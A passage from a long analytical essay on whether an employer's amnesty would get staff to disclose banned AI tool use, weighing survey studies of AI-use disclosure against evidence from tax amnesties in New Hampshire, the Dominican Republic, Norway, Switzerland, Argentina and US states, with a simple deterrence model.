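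Many others don't think they are hiding anything. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, and found that freelancers most commonly disclosed AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two thirds believed that clients could usually recognise it from the work. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. One freelancer took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". An employer could learn a good deal from people like this by asking each of them directly, without needing to offer an amnesty.

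Hwang and colleagues also showed real client policies to 100 more freelancers and asked how they would respond. The freelancers tended to disclose more readily under policies that encouraged AI, but clients were more likely to demand disclosure when their policy discouraged or prohibited AI. An employer that bans AI is in the same position as those clients, because it most wants disclosure from the people least inclined to give it. Freelancers don't have a manager or a disciplinary record, so the comparison with employees is loose, but employees probably also disclose more readily under policies that encourage AI.

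*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that the respondents most willing to disclose their AI use were concerned about taking credit for work that AI had done. Others said they would be ashamed to admit using the tools. The first group may come forward without an amnesty, and an amnesty may not be enough to persuade the second. That leaves employees who would disclose their use if they were safe from punishment. The surveys described earlier don't show how many such employees there are, because they measure how many people hide their AI use much better than they measure why.

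### What could change the choice

The most direct way to get more disclosures is to make past use easier to discover. The firm could announce that it will search its old network logs once the amnesty closes. In the worked example, that would be enough if it raised the chance of discovery above 4%. But the logs would not show use on personal phones, and employees may be good at judging how little the firm can find out.

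Past AI use is hard to spot in finished work. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 paid research participants on the platform Prolific to records of the studies they had completed. Among submissions with a payment decision, they found 60 in which a participant had used ChatGPT although the instructions visibly prohibited AI. Researchers had approved and paid for all 60.

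#### Anonymity

Anonymous disclosure should remove the risk to reputation. Sehgal and colleagues tested whether it makes people more open. They asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 workers saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. The researchers compared the average counts for lists with and without the statement about AI, and estimated that 14.2% had used it. The difference between the two percentages was small enough to be due to chance.

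The donated histories suggest that both figures are far too low. Of the 408 donors, all weekly ChatGPT users, 68.4% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used it weekly. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole survey sample should have said yes, even if nobody else had used AI. Anonymity did little to close this gap. Some workers may simply have forgotten, since ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the donors' submissions, and people who donate their chat histories may be unusual.

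Anonymity may also not help because the firm can't pardon someone it can't identify. In the worked example, an employee who reports anonymously still faces the 1-point risk from her past use. With an approved tool, she ends up with 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, the same as if she had switched silently, and she also has to fill in a form.

Someone has to know who leaked the data before it can be deleted. An outside lawyer could collect the employees' names and pass only the affected documents to the organisation. In a small team, though, the name of the contract may be enough to identify the person who handles it.

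#### Rewards

A reward of more than 3 points would make disclosure the best choice in the example, with or without an approved tool. Staff who obeyed the ban would get nothing and would have good reason to resent the reward. Some might invent a breach to collect it.

Employees may realistically exaggerate their AI use. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The answers differed by 30 points, which the researchers attribute largely to shame, although KQED notes that students may also overestimate their peers' use. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that people could instead overreport their use in workplaces where employers want them to use AI. A reward would encourage such overreporting.

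A firm could reward employees for reporting useful AI workflows rather than for reporting breaches. Employees would then tell it about an invoice check that takes ten minutes, but probably not about the customer list someone pasted into the AI tool to build it.

#### Managers who disclose first

A manager who admits to using AI gives her staff some idea of how she would judge them, since frequent AI users in Reif and colleagues' experiments were less inclined to think AI users lazy. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, also provides weak support. Eight of the students said they disclosed their use selectively, to close friends or where others already used AI openly. Most of the 19 still hid it from classmates and instructors.

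A manager who discloses her own AI use may lose some of her employees' trust. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had written a letter dismissing a colleague. Those who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large, and a dismissal letter is a particularly bad task to give a chatbot. A manager would do better to start by disclosing a more routine use.

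A director who says that AI helped with her quarterly presentation hasn't taken the risk she is asking of an employee who pasted a client's contract into an AI tool, and staff may notice. To set a useful example, she would have to disclose breaking the same rule, if she has.

#### Access to the tool in return for disclosure

The firm could also give the approved tool only to people who disclose. In the worked example, this makes disclosing the employee's best option, which a pardon alone does not. Carrying on yields −2, stopping silently yields −1 because the employee no longer gets the tool, and disclosing yields 1.6.

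That result depends on the higher chance of detection. If the chance were still 5%, carrying on would yield 3 points, and she would keep using the unapproved chatbot. If the firm had offered the tool to everyone, she would have switched to it for 4.6 points. The condition would have stopped her from switching without getting her to disclose, and her prompts would still be leaking.

The disclosure condition would also shut out employees who never used AI, because they followed the rules and have nothing to disclose. If the firm lets in employees who declare no past use, anyone who wants to hide a breach can make the same declaration.

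The firm could treat a false declaration as a serious offence. But if the chance of discovery is 1%, an employee who loses 4 points by disclosing would tell the truth only if the penalty for lying exceeded 400 points. If dismissal counts as 100 points, the firm has no penalty that large.

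## What participants in tax amnesties did afterwards

The employee who does best by staying silent and the points she stands to lose are hypothetical. Tax amnesties have put real people in a similar position. They were hiding money rather than AI use, but they too had broken a rule, were offered forgiveness and could often have kept quiet. Tax authorities have records of who came forward and what they paid in later years.

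In a tax amnesty, a government lets people pay overdue tax without some or all of the usual fines, interest and risk of prosecution. In *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023) counted 184 amnesties in 84 countries since 2000. Most are short, but researchers also use the word for schemes with no closing date, such as those in Norway and Switzerland. Each Swiss taxpayer can use the scheme only once.

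The government usually forgives the fine but still wants the tax. Suppose a Swiss taxpayer has hidden an account on which she owes 20,000 francs. If the authorities find it, she will normally have to pay the tax and a fine of the same size, according to Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*. That makes 40,000 francs. If she comes forward, she pays 20,000. Leaving aside interest and embarrassment, she saves money by disclosing only if

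p × (T + F) > T

where p is the chance of detection, T is the tax and F is the fine. With a fine equal to the tax, p has to be above one half. Swiss fines can range from a third of the tax to three times the tax, so the threshold can be anywhere from 75% down to 25%. Cautious people, and people who fear prison, will disclose at lower odds. But someone who puts her chance of detection at one in twenty has an expected loss of 2,000 francs, and she would be paying 20,000 to get rid of it. The tax discourages her from disclosing in the same way as the loss of reputation discouraged the employee.

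### Debts the state already knew about

People can join a tax amnesty without disclosing anything. From 1 December 2025 to 15 February 2026, New Hampshire waived all penalties and half the interest on overdue taxes. The amnesty raised $103.8 million (Rayno, *State Tax Amnesty Program Adds $103.8 Million to State Coffers*, 2026), while the state had projected only $5 million (Bloomberg Tax, *New Hampshire Collects $100 Million Under Tax Amnesty Program*, 2026). NHFPI's *Business Tax Receipts Dominate Tax Amnesty Program* breaks down most of the total.

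| Source of the money | Amount | Returns | Average per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing audit cases | $79.5 million | 692 | $115,000 |
| Existing collection cases | $11.0 million | 1,780 | $6,200 |
| New filers | $3.4 million | 850 | $4,000 |

The remaining $9.9 million, approximately, came from routine payments and assessments. More than three quarters of the money came from taxpayers the state was already auditing, and another tenth came from debts it was already trying to collect. New filers, the group that most clearly came forward, accounted for about a quarter of the returns in the table but only 3% of the revenue.

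An audit doesn't guarantee payment, because a business can dispute an assessment for years. The amnesty may have persuaded some businesses to settle. The new filers may also go on paying in later years, although some of what they paid was under a tax that New Hampshire has since repealed. But the state gave up about $4.0 million in penalties and $13.4 million in interest that it would have received if the same people had paid without the amnesty, and the total is five times what the new filers paid.

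Indiana held a tax amnesty in the summer of 2026, and its revenue department told The Pew Charitable Trusts that amnesties "will reduce your collection numbers for the next two years". Justin Ross, an Indiana University economist interviewed by Pew, thinks states should exclude debts they already know about, because they can collect those anyway. He sees more value in amnesties for old debts, which are harder and more expensive to pursue.

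Norway's rules come closer to this. Taxpayers there escape penalties only if they disclose voluntarily and an investigation did not prompt them, according to *Tax Evasion and Tax Avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2021). Most of New Hampshire's $79.5 million would probably not have qualified under such a rule. Therefore, the total an amnesty raises is a poor measure of disclosure unless we also know how much of it the authority had already found.

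### An experiment with 125,450 debtors

Gil and colleagues worked with the tax authority of the Dominican Republic, which estimated that the country's evasion rate for corporate income tax was 62% in 2017. In 2020 a new law let people settle tax debts the authority knew about by paying 70% of what they owed. To clear debts it did not know about, they could pay 3.5% of the average net revenue they had declared for the previous three years.

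In October 2020 the researchers divided 56,766 firms and 68,684 individuals with known tax debts into five groups of about 25,000. They randomized by representative (the accountant or other person who handled the debtor's tax account) so that nobody would receive two different messages. The average debt was about $41,000 and a little over four years old.

The first group received no message. The second received a reminder explaining the amnesty and how to join it. The other three received the same reminder, each with a different extra paragraph in bold. One group's paragraph appealed to them to help the country through the pandemic. Another's said that this was their "last chance" and that there would be no such discounts in future. The last group's warned that the authority treated failure to pay as deliberate and that it could lead to prison.

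| Message | Joined the amnesty | Paid more than their known debt | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 8.7% | $1,925 |
| Reminder only | +0.99 points | +0.49 points | +$19 (not significant) |
| Appeal to help the country | +0.68 points | +0.46 points | +$201 (not significant) |
| Last chance | +1.07 points | +0.83 points | +$161 (not significant) |
| Prison warning | +1.42 points | +0.80 points | +$491 |

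Without a message, fewer than one debtor in five joined, even though the authority already knew about the debt and was offering a discount. Every message raised that share slightly. Of every 1,000 debtors, the prison warning brought in about 14 more than no message and about 4 more than a plain reminder, though the second difference could be due to chance. *Treat remind repeat! A natural field experiment in a tax amnesty context* (Vuluku, 2026) reports a more recent trial with 43,666 people in Nairobi who were behind on their tax, and concludes that simple information may improve compliance as much as messages designed to exploit people's psychology.

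The messages differed much more in their effect on payments. Only the prison warning raised payments by a statistically significant amount, about 25%. It raised the number of participants by only about 8%, so the additional money must have come partly from larger payments. Most of the additional money came from firms.

The second column of figures comes closest to measuring disclosure in the ordinary sense, because anyone who paid more than their known debt was admitting to tax that the authority had not found. It probably undercounts these people. The researchers could see only each debtor's total payment, so someone who admitted a hidden debt but had not yet paid off the known one would not appear. The prison warning raised the average payment above known debt by $275, or 42%, although the paper's abstract gives 48%. The $275 estimate is less certain than the estimate for total payments.

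Large firms joined more often than small ones and responded more to the messages. Among the largest fifth of employers, with more than 16 employees, 44.7% joined without any message. The prison warning added 6.4 percentage points and the last-chance message 5.9. Among taxpayers with one employee or none, 14.6% joined without a message, and neither warning added as much as one point. Gil and colleagues suggest that this is because large firms expect the tax authority to audit them, which it does more often than it audits small firms. In a revised version of the paper from November 2023, they also found that people with older debts were less likely to join. They had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less weight.

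All five groups could join the amnesty, so the experiment measured the effect of different messages about it. It does not show what the debtors would have paid without an amnesty. The prison warning concerned the severity of the punishment, not the chance of detection. It described a law that was already in force, so it worked by changing what debtors believed or had in mind. Debtors had some reason to doubt the last-chance message, because the country had held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, and it moved the deadline for this one from January to December 2021.

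The amnesty as a whole recovered $263 million of the $5.2 billion in known debts, or 5%. An amnesty and an effective letter would not have been enough on their own to collect most of the debt.

### Disclosure when detection is about to rise

Evaders responded far more strongly once governments could find their money. Norwegians who disclose hidden assets owe up to ten years of back taxes but no penalty. Those who are caught can owe an additional 60% of the tax and, in the most serious cases, go to prison for up to six years. Even so, before 2008 the authorities had virtually no way of finding offshore accounts, and few people used the disclosure scheme.

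Between October 2008 and August 2009, Norway signed treaties with Jersey, the Cayman Islands, Luxembourg and Switzerland that let it ask for information about particular bank accounts. A first wave of disclosures followed. A second came after November 2013, when Norway and many other countries, including important tax havens, signed a convention on exchanging such information automatically. About 1,500 people had come forward by 2016.

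The treaties may not be the only cause. Alstadsæter and colleagues point out that leaks from banks and law firms in tax havens also alarmed evaders in these years. In 2007 a mayor of Oslo resigned after his former son-in-law accused him of hiding money in Swiss accounts, and the Norwegian press covered the case widely. But these events would also have made evaders more afraid of exposure, so they fit the same explanation.

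The numbers were much larger in Switzerland. Swiss banks do not report their customers' accounts to the Swiss tax authorities, so evasion had been easy even for people of fairly ordinary means. The country opened its disclosure scheme in 2010, and it was announced in 2013 that governments would start exchanging information on foreign accounts automatically by 2017. Nearly 3% of all taxpayers (155,658 people) used the scheme between 2010 and 2020. Baselgia compared them with a group that the exchange did not affect and estimated that the exchange had prompted about 107,000 of them to come forward. In a 2025 version of the paper, Baselgia puts the assets they disclosed at 42.3 billion francs, more than 6% of the country's annual output.

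Some of the moderately wealthy participants also declared real estate, which the exchange of information does not cover. They may have misunderstood what the authorities would learn, or they may have decided to settle everything at once. Baselgia found no such disclosures among the wealthiest tenth. After 2017 the participants came increasingly from the middle of the wealth distribution, perhaps because richer evaders could hide their money better and so felt less threatened. This matches the deterrence formula, which predicts that the people who are hardest to catch will come forward least.

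Argentina held amnesties in 2009 and from 2013 to 2015 that brought in assets worth between 0.5% and 1.3% of the country's annual output and had no noticeable effect on how many people declared their wealth. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) describes a later amnesty, in which about 255,000 people and firms disclosed assets worth $117 billion, or 21% of annual output, between August 2016 and March 2017. Four fifths of those assets were abroad.

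By 2016 Argentina had agreed to exchange bank information with Switzerland, Uruguay, the US and others. The Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, had appeared a few months before that year's amnesty. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo think the credible threat of detection was probably the most important difference from the earlier amnesties. As evidence, they point out that 86% of the foreign bank deposits people disclosed were in the US, Switzerland and Uruguay.

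But the 2016 scheme was also generous and well advertised. Participants generally paid between nothing and 15% of the value of what they disclosed, depending on the amount and the date, and the government forgave both the unpaid tax and the fines. It cut the wealth tax for the following years and promised to spend the proceeds on pensions. It also rewarded people who had obeyed the law, by exempting them from the wealth tax for three years if they had filed in the previous two and did not use the amnesty. Argentines also disclosed domestic assets worth more than 3% of annual output, although the authorities had not become any better at finding those. These disclosures alone would have made the amnesty a success by the standards of the earlier ones. Fear of detection was therefore not the only reason people came forward, and it is unknown how much each measure contributed.

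More detection can also lead people to correct their conduct without using the amnesty. Alstadsæter et al. and Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo both cite research on the US, where some people with undeclared foreign accounts simply began to report them or brought the money home. Tax researchers call this quiet disclosure, and it is the closest tax equivalent to silent switching. But in Argentina nearly everyone who disclosed did so through the scheme, perhaps because it also cancelled the tax they owed for earlier years. Someone who started declaring an account without joining would have drawn attention to it and remained liable for those years.

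### Whether participants went on complying

Most people who file a tax return during an amnesty seem to file again afterwards. Christian, Gupta and Young (2002), in *Evidence on Subsequent Filing From the State of Michigan's Income Tax Amnesty*, followed individual participants through the state's records. About nine tenths of those who used the amnesty to correct an earlier return filed again in later years, as did about two thirds of the new filers.

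The two-thirds figure for new filers is more encouraging than the nine-tenths figure for people who corrected an old return, because the new filers had not been filing before. The people who corrected a return were already in the habit of filing, so their figure may be no better than it was before the amnesty. Some of the new filers who didn't file again may have moved to another state or died, but probably not all of them. The later returns may not have been honest, though, and the sums were small. Michigan gained an estimated 5,500 taxpayers, who added about 0.1% to its income tax revenue.

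A 2017 amnesty in Zambia had similar results. *Forgiveness or loophole?* (Msoni, 2026) found that it brought small and medium-sized firms back into contact with the tax authority. Eligible firms became 17% to 17.9% more likely to report any sales and 16.5% more likely to pay any tax, but the amnesty had no significant effect on how much firms reported or paid. The study compared firms by eligibility, and some eligible firms will not have taken part, so the effect on actual participants could be larger.

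We would not expect effects of this size to change a whole country's tax revenue much. *Do Tax Amnesties Work?* (Alm, Martinez-Vazquez and Wallace, 2009) found that several Russian amnesties in the 1990s had little effect on total revenue in either the short or the long run. Under the first, businesses had from 27 October to 30 November 1993 to disclose and pay what they owed, and faced a penalty of three times the tax on anything the authorities found later. When the government changed the terms in 1996, it also expected the tax service to carry out more audits, but did not plan to give it more money to do so.

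Total revenue is an imprecise measure of what participants did. If a few thousand firms had joined and paid faithfully for years, the upheavals of the Russian economy could have hidden the effect. Other taxpayers could also have offset it by paying less because they expected another amnesty, a possibility Alm and colleagues take seriously.

#### Later payments in the Dominican Republic

In their 2023 papers, Gil and colleagues looked for a backlash by comparing income tax payments in the two years before and after the amnesty. They found no significant fall in any of the groups that received a message. For the group that received the prison warning, they estimated a fall of $27 a year, against an average payment of about $2,400.

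"No evidence" of a backlash is a weak result, because the margin of error around that estimate is about $540 either way. The data can't rule out a fall of $245 a year, which would have cancelled the $491 gain from the warning in about two years. The warning also persuaded only 14 more people in every 1,000 to join, so even a large change in their later behaviour would barely move the average for the whole group.

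The final version of the research is also slightly less favourable. In the abstract of *Toward an understanding of tax amnesty take-up*, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2024) write that the gains were "only slightly undone by reductions in subsequent tax payments". That need not contradict the earlier estimate, which was already a little below zero. But anyone who cites the 2023 papers to show that the amnesty had no later cost should mention that the researchers reported a small one in 2024.

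Two studies of local property tax amnesties in Argentina reported opposite results for later compliance. Castro reports in *Research Insights* that clearer notices in the city of Santa Fe persuaded more people to join an amnesty and raised more money, but that participants then put off paying later bills. Gil and colleagues cite a study by Lauletta and Campos in which an Argentine property tax amnesty improved later compliance. The results may differ because of the amnesties' terms or how well each authority followed up unpaid bills.

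#### People who disclosed hidden wealth

The best evidence of lasting compliance comes from people who had hidden money abroad. In Switzerland, participants' reported wealth rose by about 50% on average relative to similar taxpayers when they came forward, and stayed at that level in the following years. Wealthier participants disclosed less in proportion to what they had already declared, but the increase lasted in every group.

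Norwegian participants' reported wealth rose by about 60%, their reported income by 25% and the tax they paid by 30%. Alstadsæter and colleagues followed them for four years and found no clear decline. They also found little sign that participants had replaced illegal evasion with legal ways of reducing their tax, such as holding companies or a move abroad. Participants had paid about 20% less tax than other people with the same wealth and earnings before disclosing, and paid about 5% more afterwards.

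Participants are unlikely to be typical evaders, since they chose to come forward. To test how much this mattered, Alstadsæter and colleagues reweighted their sample to resemble Norwegians whose secret accounts were exposed by a leak from a Swiss bank, and the results hardly changed. The check covers only characteristics in the tax records, such as wealth and age, so participants may still have been more anxious or more honest than the people who stayed silent.

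In Argentina, total declared wealth was still more than 50% higher five years after the amnesty. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo used published totals rather than individual records, so they could not follow particular participants. Low wealth tax rates may have helped at first, because declaring wealth cost little. But in 2019 a new government raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25%, and most of the additional wealth was still declared afterwards. The richest 0.1% reported less after the increase, and some appear to have moved their tax residence to Uruguay.

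These participants may have had little choice but to keep reporting. Once someone has declared a foreign account, the tax authority can compare each year's return with the last and ask where the money went if it disappears. In many cases the bank now reports the account too. The later returns therefore show that people did not hide the same assets again, but not that forgiveness made them more honest. They may have other assets that they never disclosed, which would not appear in any of this research.

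Most participants for whom researchers have individual records kept complying, at least on what they had disclosed. That is better than many critics of amnesties would expect, but we would expect the same if the authorities had found the accounts themselves. Baselgia made part of that comparison in Switzerland. Evaders whom the authorities caught increased their reported income by more than amnesty participants did, but their reported wealth by less. The authorities were evidently better at finding undeclared earnings than hidden accounts, so the amnesty was most useful for uncovering those accounts.

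## Whether amnesties teach people to expect forgiveness

Most participants in tax amnesties kept complying, at least on what they had disclosed. But the sixth premise of the argument for amnesty, that forgiveness does not lead to more breaches later, also covers people who did not take part. They all saw the authority forgive rule-breakers, and while some of them had broken the rule themselves and stayed silent, many had never broken it.

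An amnesty can weaken later compliance in three ways. People may expect another amnesty. They may conclude that the authority is bad at catching offenders, because an authority that could easily catch them would have little reason to pardon them. And people who obeyed the rule may resent that offenders were forgiven, and may stop making the effort to comply.

Leonard and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*, illustrate the resentment with their own driving. One usually keeps to the speed limit and wants the police to ticket people who don't. The other would like to drive faster and feels like a "chump" when faster drivers get away with it. They worry even more that an amnesty will weaken guilt. Guilt is a certain punishment, even when nobody is watching, and it costs the state nothing. If an amnesty makes evasion look forgivable and therefore trivial, the state has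 to replace guilt with audits and fines. The same could happen at work. In the survey of 615 employees described earlier, moral belief predicted willingness to break security rules far better than fear of sanctions did.

Each problem needs a different remedy. If staff expect another amnesty, the employer needs to convince them that there won't be one. That won't deter staff who think the employer can't detect breaches, and they may change their minds only when somebody is caught. If staff who obeyed the rules resent the amnesty, the employer needs to give them some benefit, as Argentina did for compliant taxpayers with a three-year exemption from wealth tax.

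An amnesty can also make later compliance easier. Leonard and Zeckhauser point out that tax evaders often have to keep cheating because an honest return would raise questions about earlier ones, and a pardon removes that reason. But *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties* (Sanchez Villalba, 2017) describes a model by Engel and Hines in which a pardon has the opposite effect. In the model, when the authorities catch an evader, they also look into earlier years. Someone pardoned for those years has less to lose if she is caught, so she evades more.

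### When an expected pardon makes a breach worthwhile

Expected forgiveness fits easily into the deterrence formula. Breaking the rule pays when

b > P × (1 − q)

where b is the unapproved tool's extra benefit over anything the employee may use legitimately, P is the expected penalty, and q is the chance that an amnesty pardons her before the employer catches her.

For the employee in the earlier example, the unapproved chatbot was worth 8 points a year and the expected penalty under the new monitoring was 10. Without any prospect of an amnesty, she should stop using it. If q, the chance of a pardon, is above 0.2, the expected penalty falls below 8 and she should carry on. If an approved tool supplies 70% of the benefit, the unapproved chatbot is worth only 2.4 points more, and she would need more than a 76% chance of a pardon to make the breach worthwhile.

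The next table gives the value of q above which breaking the rule pays, for three levels of expected penalty.

| | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approved tool (b = 8) | Pays without an amnesty | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Approved tool supplied (b = 2.4) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Suppose the amnesty convinces her that the firm is half as likely to catch her as she had thought, so the expected penalty falls from 10 to 5. If she has no approved tool, she will then break the rule even if she is sure there will never be another amnesty. If she has an approved tool, she will break the rule only if she thinks a pardon is more likely than not.

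The value of q also depends on how quickly the firm discovers breaches. Suppose the employee thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of an amnesty each year. If the firm would discover a breach within a month, an amnesty will rarely come first. If discovery would take three years, q is about 27%, which is enough to make the breach worthwhile when there is no approved tool. With an approved tool, the breach is worthwhile only if discovery would take more than 13 years.

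These figures rest on several assumptions. The employee cares only about the average outcome, and has no scruples about the rule. The next amnesty will cover what she does today, and using it will cost her nothing. The last assumption is doubtful, because she would have to disclose, and in the earlier example disclosure cost her 4 points in reputation. If we include that cost as c, breaking the rule pays when

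b > P × (1 − q) + c × q

Without an approved tool, q now has to exceed one third for the breach to benefit her. With an approved tool, the breach leaves her worse off even if a pardon is certain, because she would lose 4 points by disclosing and gain only 2.4. The embarrassment that stops employees from coming forward therefore also makes them less likely to exploit a future amnesty. This deterrent would be weaker in an office where nobody minded admitting to AI use.

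### Companies in states that repeated their amnesties

US states have held many tax amnesties at different times, so researchers can use them to test how bystanders respond. Shevlin, Thornock and Williams (2016) studied publicly traded companies from 1978 onwards in *An Examination of Firms’ Responses to Tax Forgiveness*. During the period they studied, 39 states held a total of 99 corporate income tax amnesties. Thirty of those states held more than one, and several held as many as five. States that repeated amnesties waited an average of ten years between them, the same interval assumed in the example above.

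The researchers measured each company's state effective tax rate, or its state tax expense divided by its pre-tax income. They matched each of 56,497 yearly observations of companies headquartered in amnesty states to a company of similar size, in the same industry and year, from a state that never held such an amnesty. If several companies fitted, they chose the one with the closest return on assets. They then compared how the two groups' tax rates changed, allowing for differences in official tax rates, debt, research spending and other factors.

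| Amnesties the state had held | All companies | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.60 points | −1.04 points | −0.24 points (not significant) |
| Two | −0.69 points | −1.15 points | −0.24 points (not significant) |
| Three or more | −1.25 points | −2.06 points | −0.46 points (not significant) |

In the paper's introduction, the fall after a first amnesty is 0.64 points, a figure from a slightly different version of the model. Companies in amnesty states had an average rate of 5.5%, so the rate fell by about a ninth after one amnesty and by almost a quarter after three or more. The difference between one amnesty and two could easily be due to chance, but the further fall after a third was statistically significant.

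Nearly all of the effect came from companies with below-median assets. Shevlin and colleagues expected this, because tax authorities audit the largest companies constantly, and an amnesty gives those companies little reason to think that detection has become less likely. But the difference could also come from how the effective tax rate is measured. It combines the taxes a company pays in every state where it operates. The smaller companies operated in fewer than half as many states as the larger ones, so a change in their home state would show up more clearly in their rates.

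Shevlin and colleagues estimated the lost tax revenue by multiplying the fall in smaller companies' tax rates by those companies' total income. The loss came to about $2.7 billion, or $28 million for each amnesty, spread over many years. By this estimate, amnesties raised considerably more than they lost, since the average amnesty brought in about $100 million. The loss per amnesty is also small compared with the $804 million that the average state collected in corporate taxes in 2011 alone.

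If the state would have collected more than 72% of the $100 million anyway, as New Hampshire might have with most of its amnesty money, the average amnesty lost money. The $28 million also leaves out individuals and private companies, which might have reacted more strongly or not at all.

#### How far to trust the result

States tend to hold amnesties when they are short of money, and the same conditions may affect what companies pay. Shevlin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a lower tax rate may reflect legal tax planning. Few states had never held an amnesty, and many of those did not tax corporate income, which makes them an awkward comparison group. The results held when the researchers excluded states without a corporate income tax.

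The pattern was weaker when the analysis covered only the two years on either side of each amnesty. Tax rates fell by 0.25 points around a first amnesty and did not fall around a second. The fall of 0.38 points around later ones was only marginally significant. Tax planning can take years to put into effect, so a short window may miss part of the response. On the other hand, the main analysis counts California as a state "after amnesty" for decades because of one programme in the mid-1980s, and the researchers doubt that it still influenced anyone 10 or 20 years later. Some of the long-run decline could therefore have other causes.

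The data also can't separate the three mechanisms. A company may have paid less because it expected another amnesty, thought the state was bad at finding evasion, or felt at a disadvantage against rivals that the state had forgiven. Tax administrators did give the researchers one piece of direct evidence for expected forgiveness, saying that an amnesty "changed the dialogue" because taxpayers kept lobbying for more.

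### Waiting for an amnesty that everyone knows is coming

An amnesty can affect behaviour before it starts. Jack Markell included a tax amnesty in his 2008 campaign for governor of Delaware, and the state held it in 2009. A business that had heard about it could have kept the sales tax it collected as an interest-free loan and paid it back during the amnesty.

Ross and Buckwalter (2013), in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, used state revenue to test whether taxpayers delay payment in the hope of an amnesty. Of the 106 state amnesties they studied between 1982 and 2011, 81 did not cover recent debts, so taxpayers could gain by delaying payment only before the other 25. If people were delaying on purpose, revenue in the months before an amnesty should have grown faster in states that excluded recent debts.

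It did grow faster in every version of the analysis, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. Ross and Buckwalter conclude that deliberately delayed payments made up 4.3% to 6.4% of what an average amnesty recovered, or 12.9% to 16.5% by a method intended to correct for how states chose their rules.

Those percentages seem to contain an arithmetical error. The estimates behind them are changes in the logarithm of revenue. The conversion treats an estimate of 0.030 as 0.030%, when it means that revenue was about 3% higher. That would mean people delayed paying about 3% of a quarter's revenue, roughly as much as an average amnesty brings in. The corrective method would put the figure at 9% to 12%. Delays on that scale are hard to believe, so the comparison probably also reflects other differences between the states. The results are consistent with some people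 delaying payment, but they don't reliably show how many.

Other evidence suggests that some people do expect forgiveness. Participants in a 1997 Arkansas tax amnesty had to explain in writing why they had not paid, and 44% gave reasons that researchers classed as intentional. Ross and Buckwalter also report that accounting consultants often advise companies that discover an unpaid state tax to look for an amnesty before reporting it.

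#### When forgiveness is always available

A disclosure scheme with no closing date gives people more reason to expect forgiveness, because they don't have to guess whether a pardon will come. In 2009 the US opened a programme that reduced penalties for people who disclosed offshore accounts. Langenmayr reports in *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* that by late 2015 more than 54,000 taxpayers had come forward and the government had collected over $8 billion. Langenmayr also compared deposits in offshore banking centres held by US residents with those held by residents of other countries, and found that US residents' deposits rose significantly after the programme began.

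The explanation is that the programme lets evaders hide money while the chance of detection is low and come forward only if it rises. They can therefore largely ignore the possibility that detection will improve later, which they would otherwise have to consider from the start.

Offshore deposits can be legal, so the increase is only indirect evidence of evasion. Langenmayr nevertheless favours such programmes, because they raise revenue overall once we count the cost of assessing hidden income. Two thirds of the German tax offices surveyed said a voluntary disclosure cut their working time on a case by more than 80%. A government can reasonably accept somewhat more evasion in return for more revenue at lower cost. An employer could make a similar trade-off with a standing no-blame channel, but only if the value of what it learned outweighed the harm from the additional breaches.

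### How an expectation can bring about the next amnesty

Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner (2014), in *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties*, argue that expectations of an amnesty can be self-fulfilling. In their model, taxpayers who expect an amnesty declare less income at first and plan to declare the rest when it comes. Revenue falls, so the government needs money more and has a stronger reason to hold an amnesty. This confirms the taxpayers' expectation, and they declare even less.

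The same economy can therefore settle in very different states. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an amnesty is unlikely and people declare a little under half of their income. When the government's need for money rises, two further outcomes become possible, in which an amnesty is almost certain and people declare almost no income. Which outcome occurs depends on what people believe about one another. A firm could end up in the same position if so many employees hoped for a pardon and broke its AI rule that it could no longer discipline them all.

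The evidence for the model comes from US state tax amnesties between 1981 and 2011, and it is weaker than the theory. Bayer and colleagues had no record of what taxpayers expected, so they used the number of amnesties other states had held in the previous year as a proxy. They found that a state was slightly more likely to hold an amnesty after a year in which many other states had held one. But Ross and Buckwalter found that states often modelled their amnesties on recent ones in other states, which would produce the same pattern even if taxpayers did not expect an amnesty.

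Bayer and colleagues also tested the state's own history, using a measure based on whether it had gone eight years without an amnesty under the same party. This made no significant difference, although we would expect a state's own history to shape local taxpayers' beliefs more than events in other states do. The study is better evidence that states hold amnesties when they need money, since higher spending, lower revenue and rising debt all made one more likely.

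### Studies that found no lasting harm

Several studies have found that tax amnesties had no long-run effect on total revenue. According to Sanchez Villalba, Alm and Beck found that Colorado's 1985 amnesty had virtually no lasting effect on the level or trend of tax collections. They suspected that revenue might well have fallen if the state had not followed the amnesty with stiffer penalties.

Sanchez Villalba studied the Argentine province of Tucumán, which held 17 tax amnesties between 1978 and 1999, or about one every 15 months. If repeated amnesties destroy compliance anywhere, we would expect them to do so there. Revenue rose by about 6% of its monthly average two months after an amnesty began, then fell by the same amount the following month. Sanchez Villalba found no long-run effect and concluded that the amnesties only brought payments forward.

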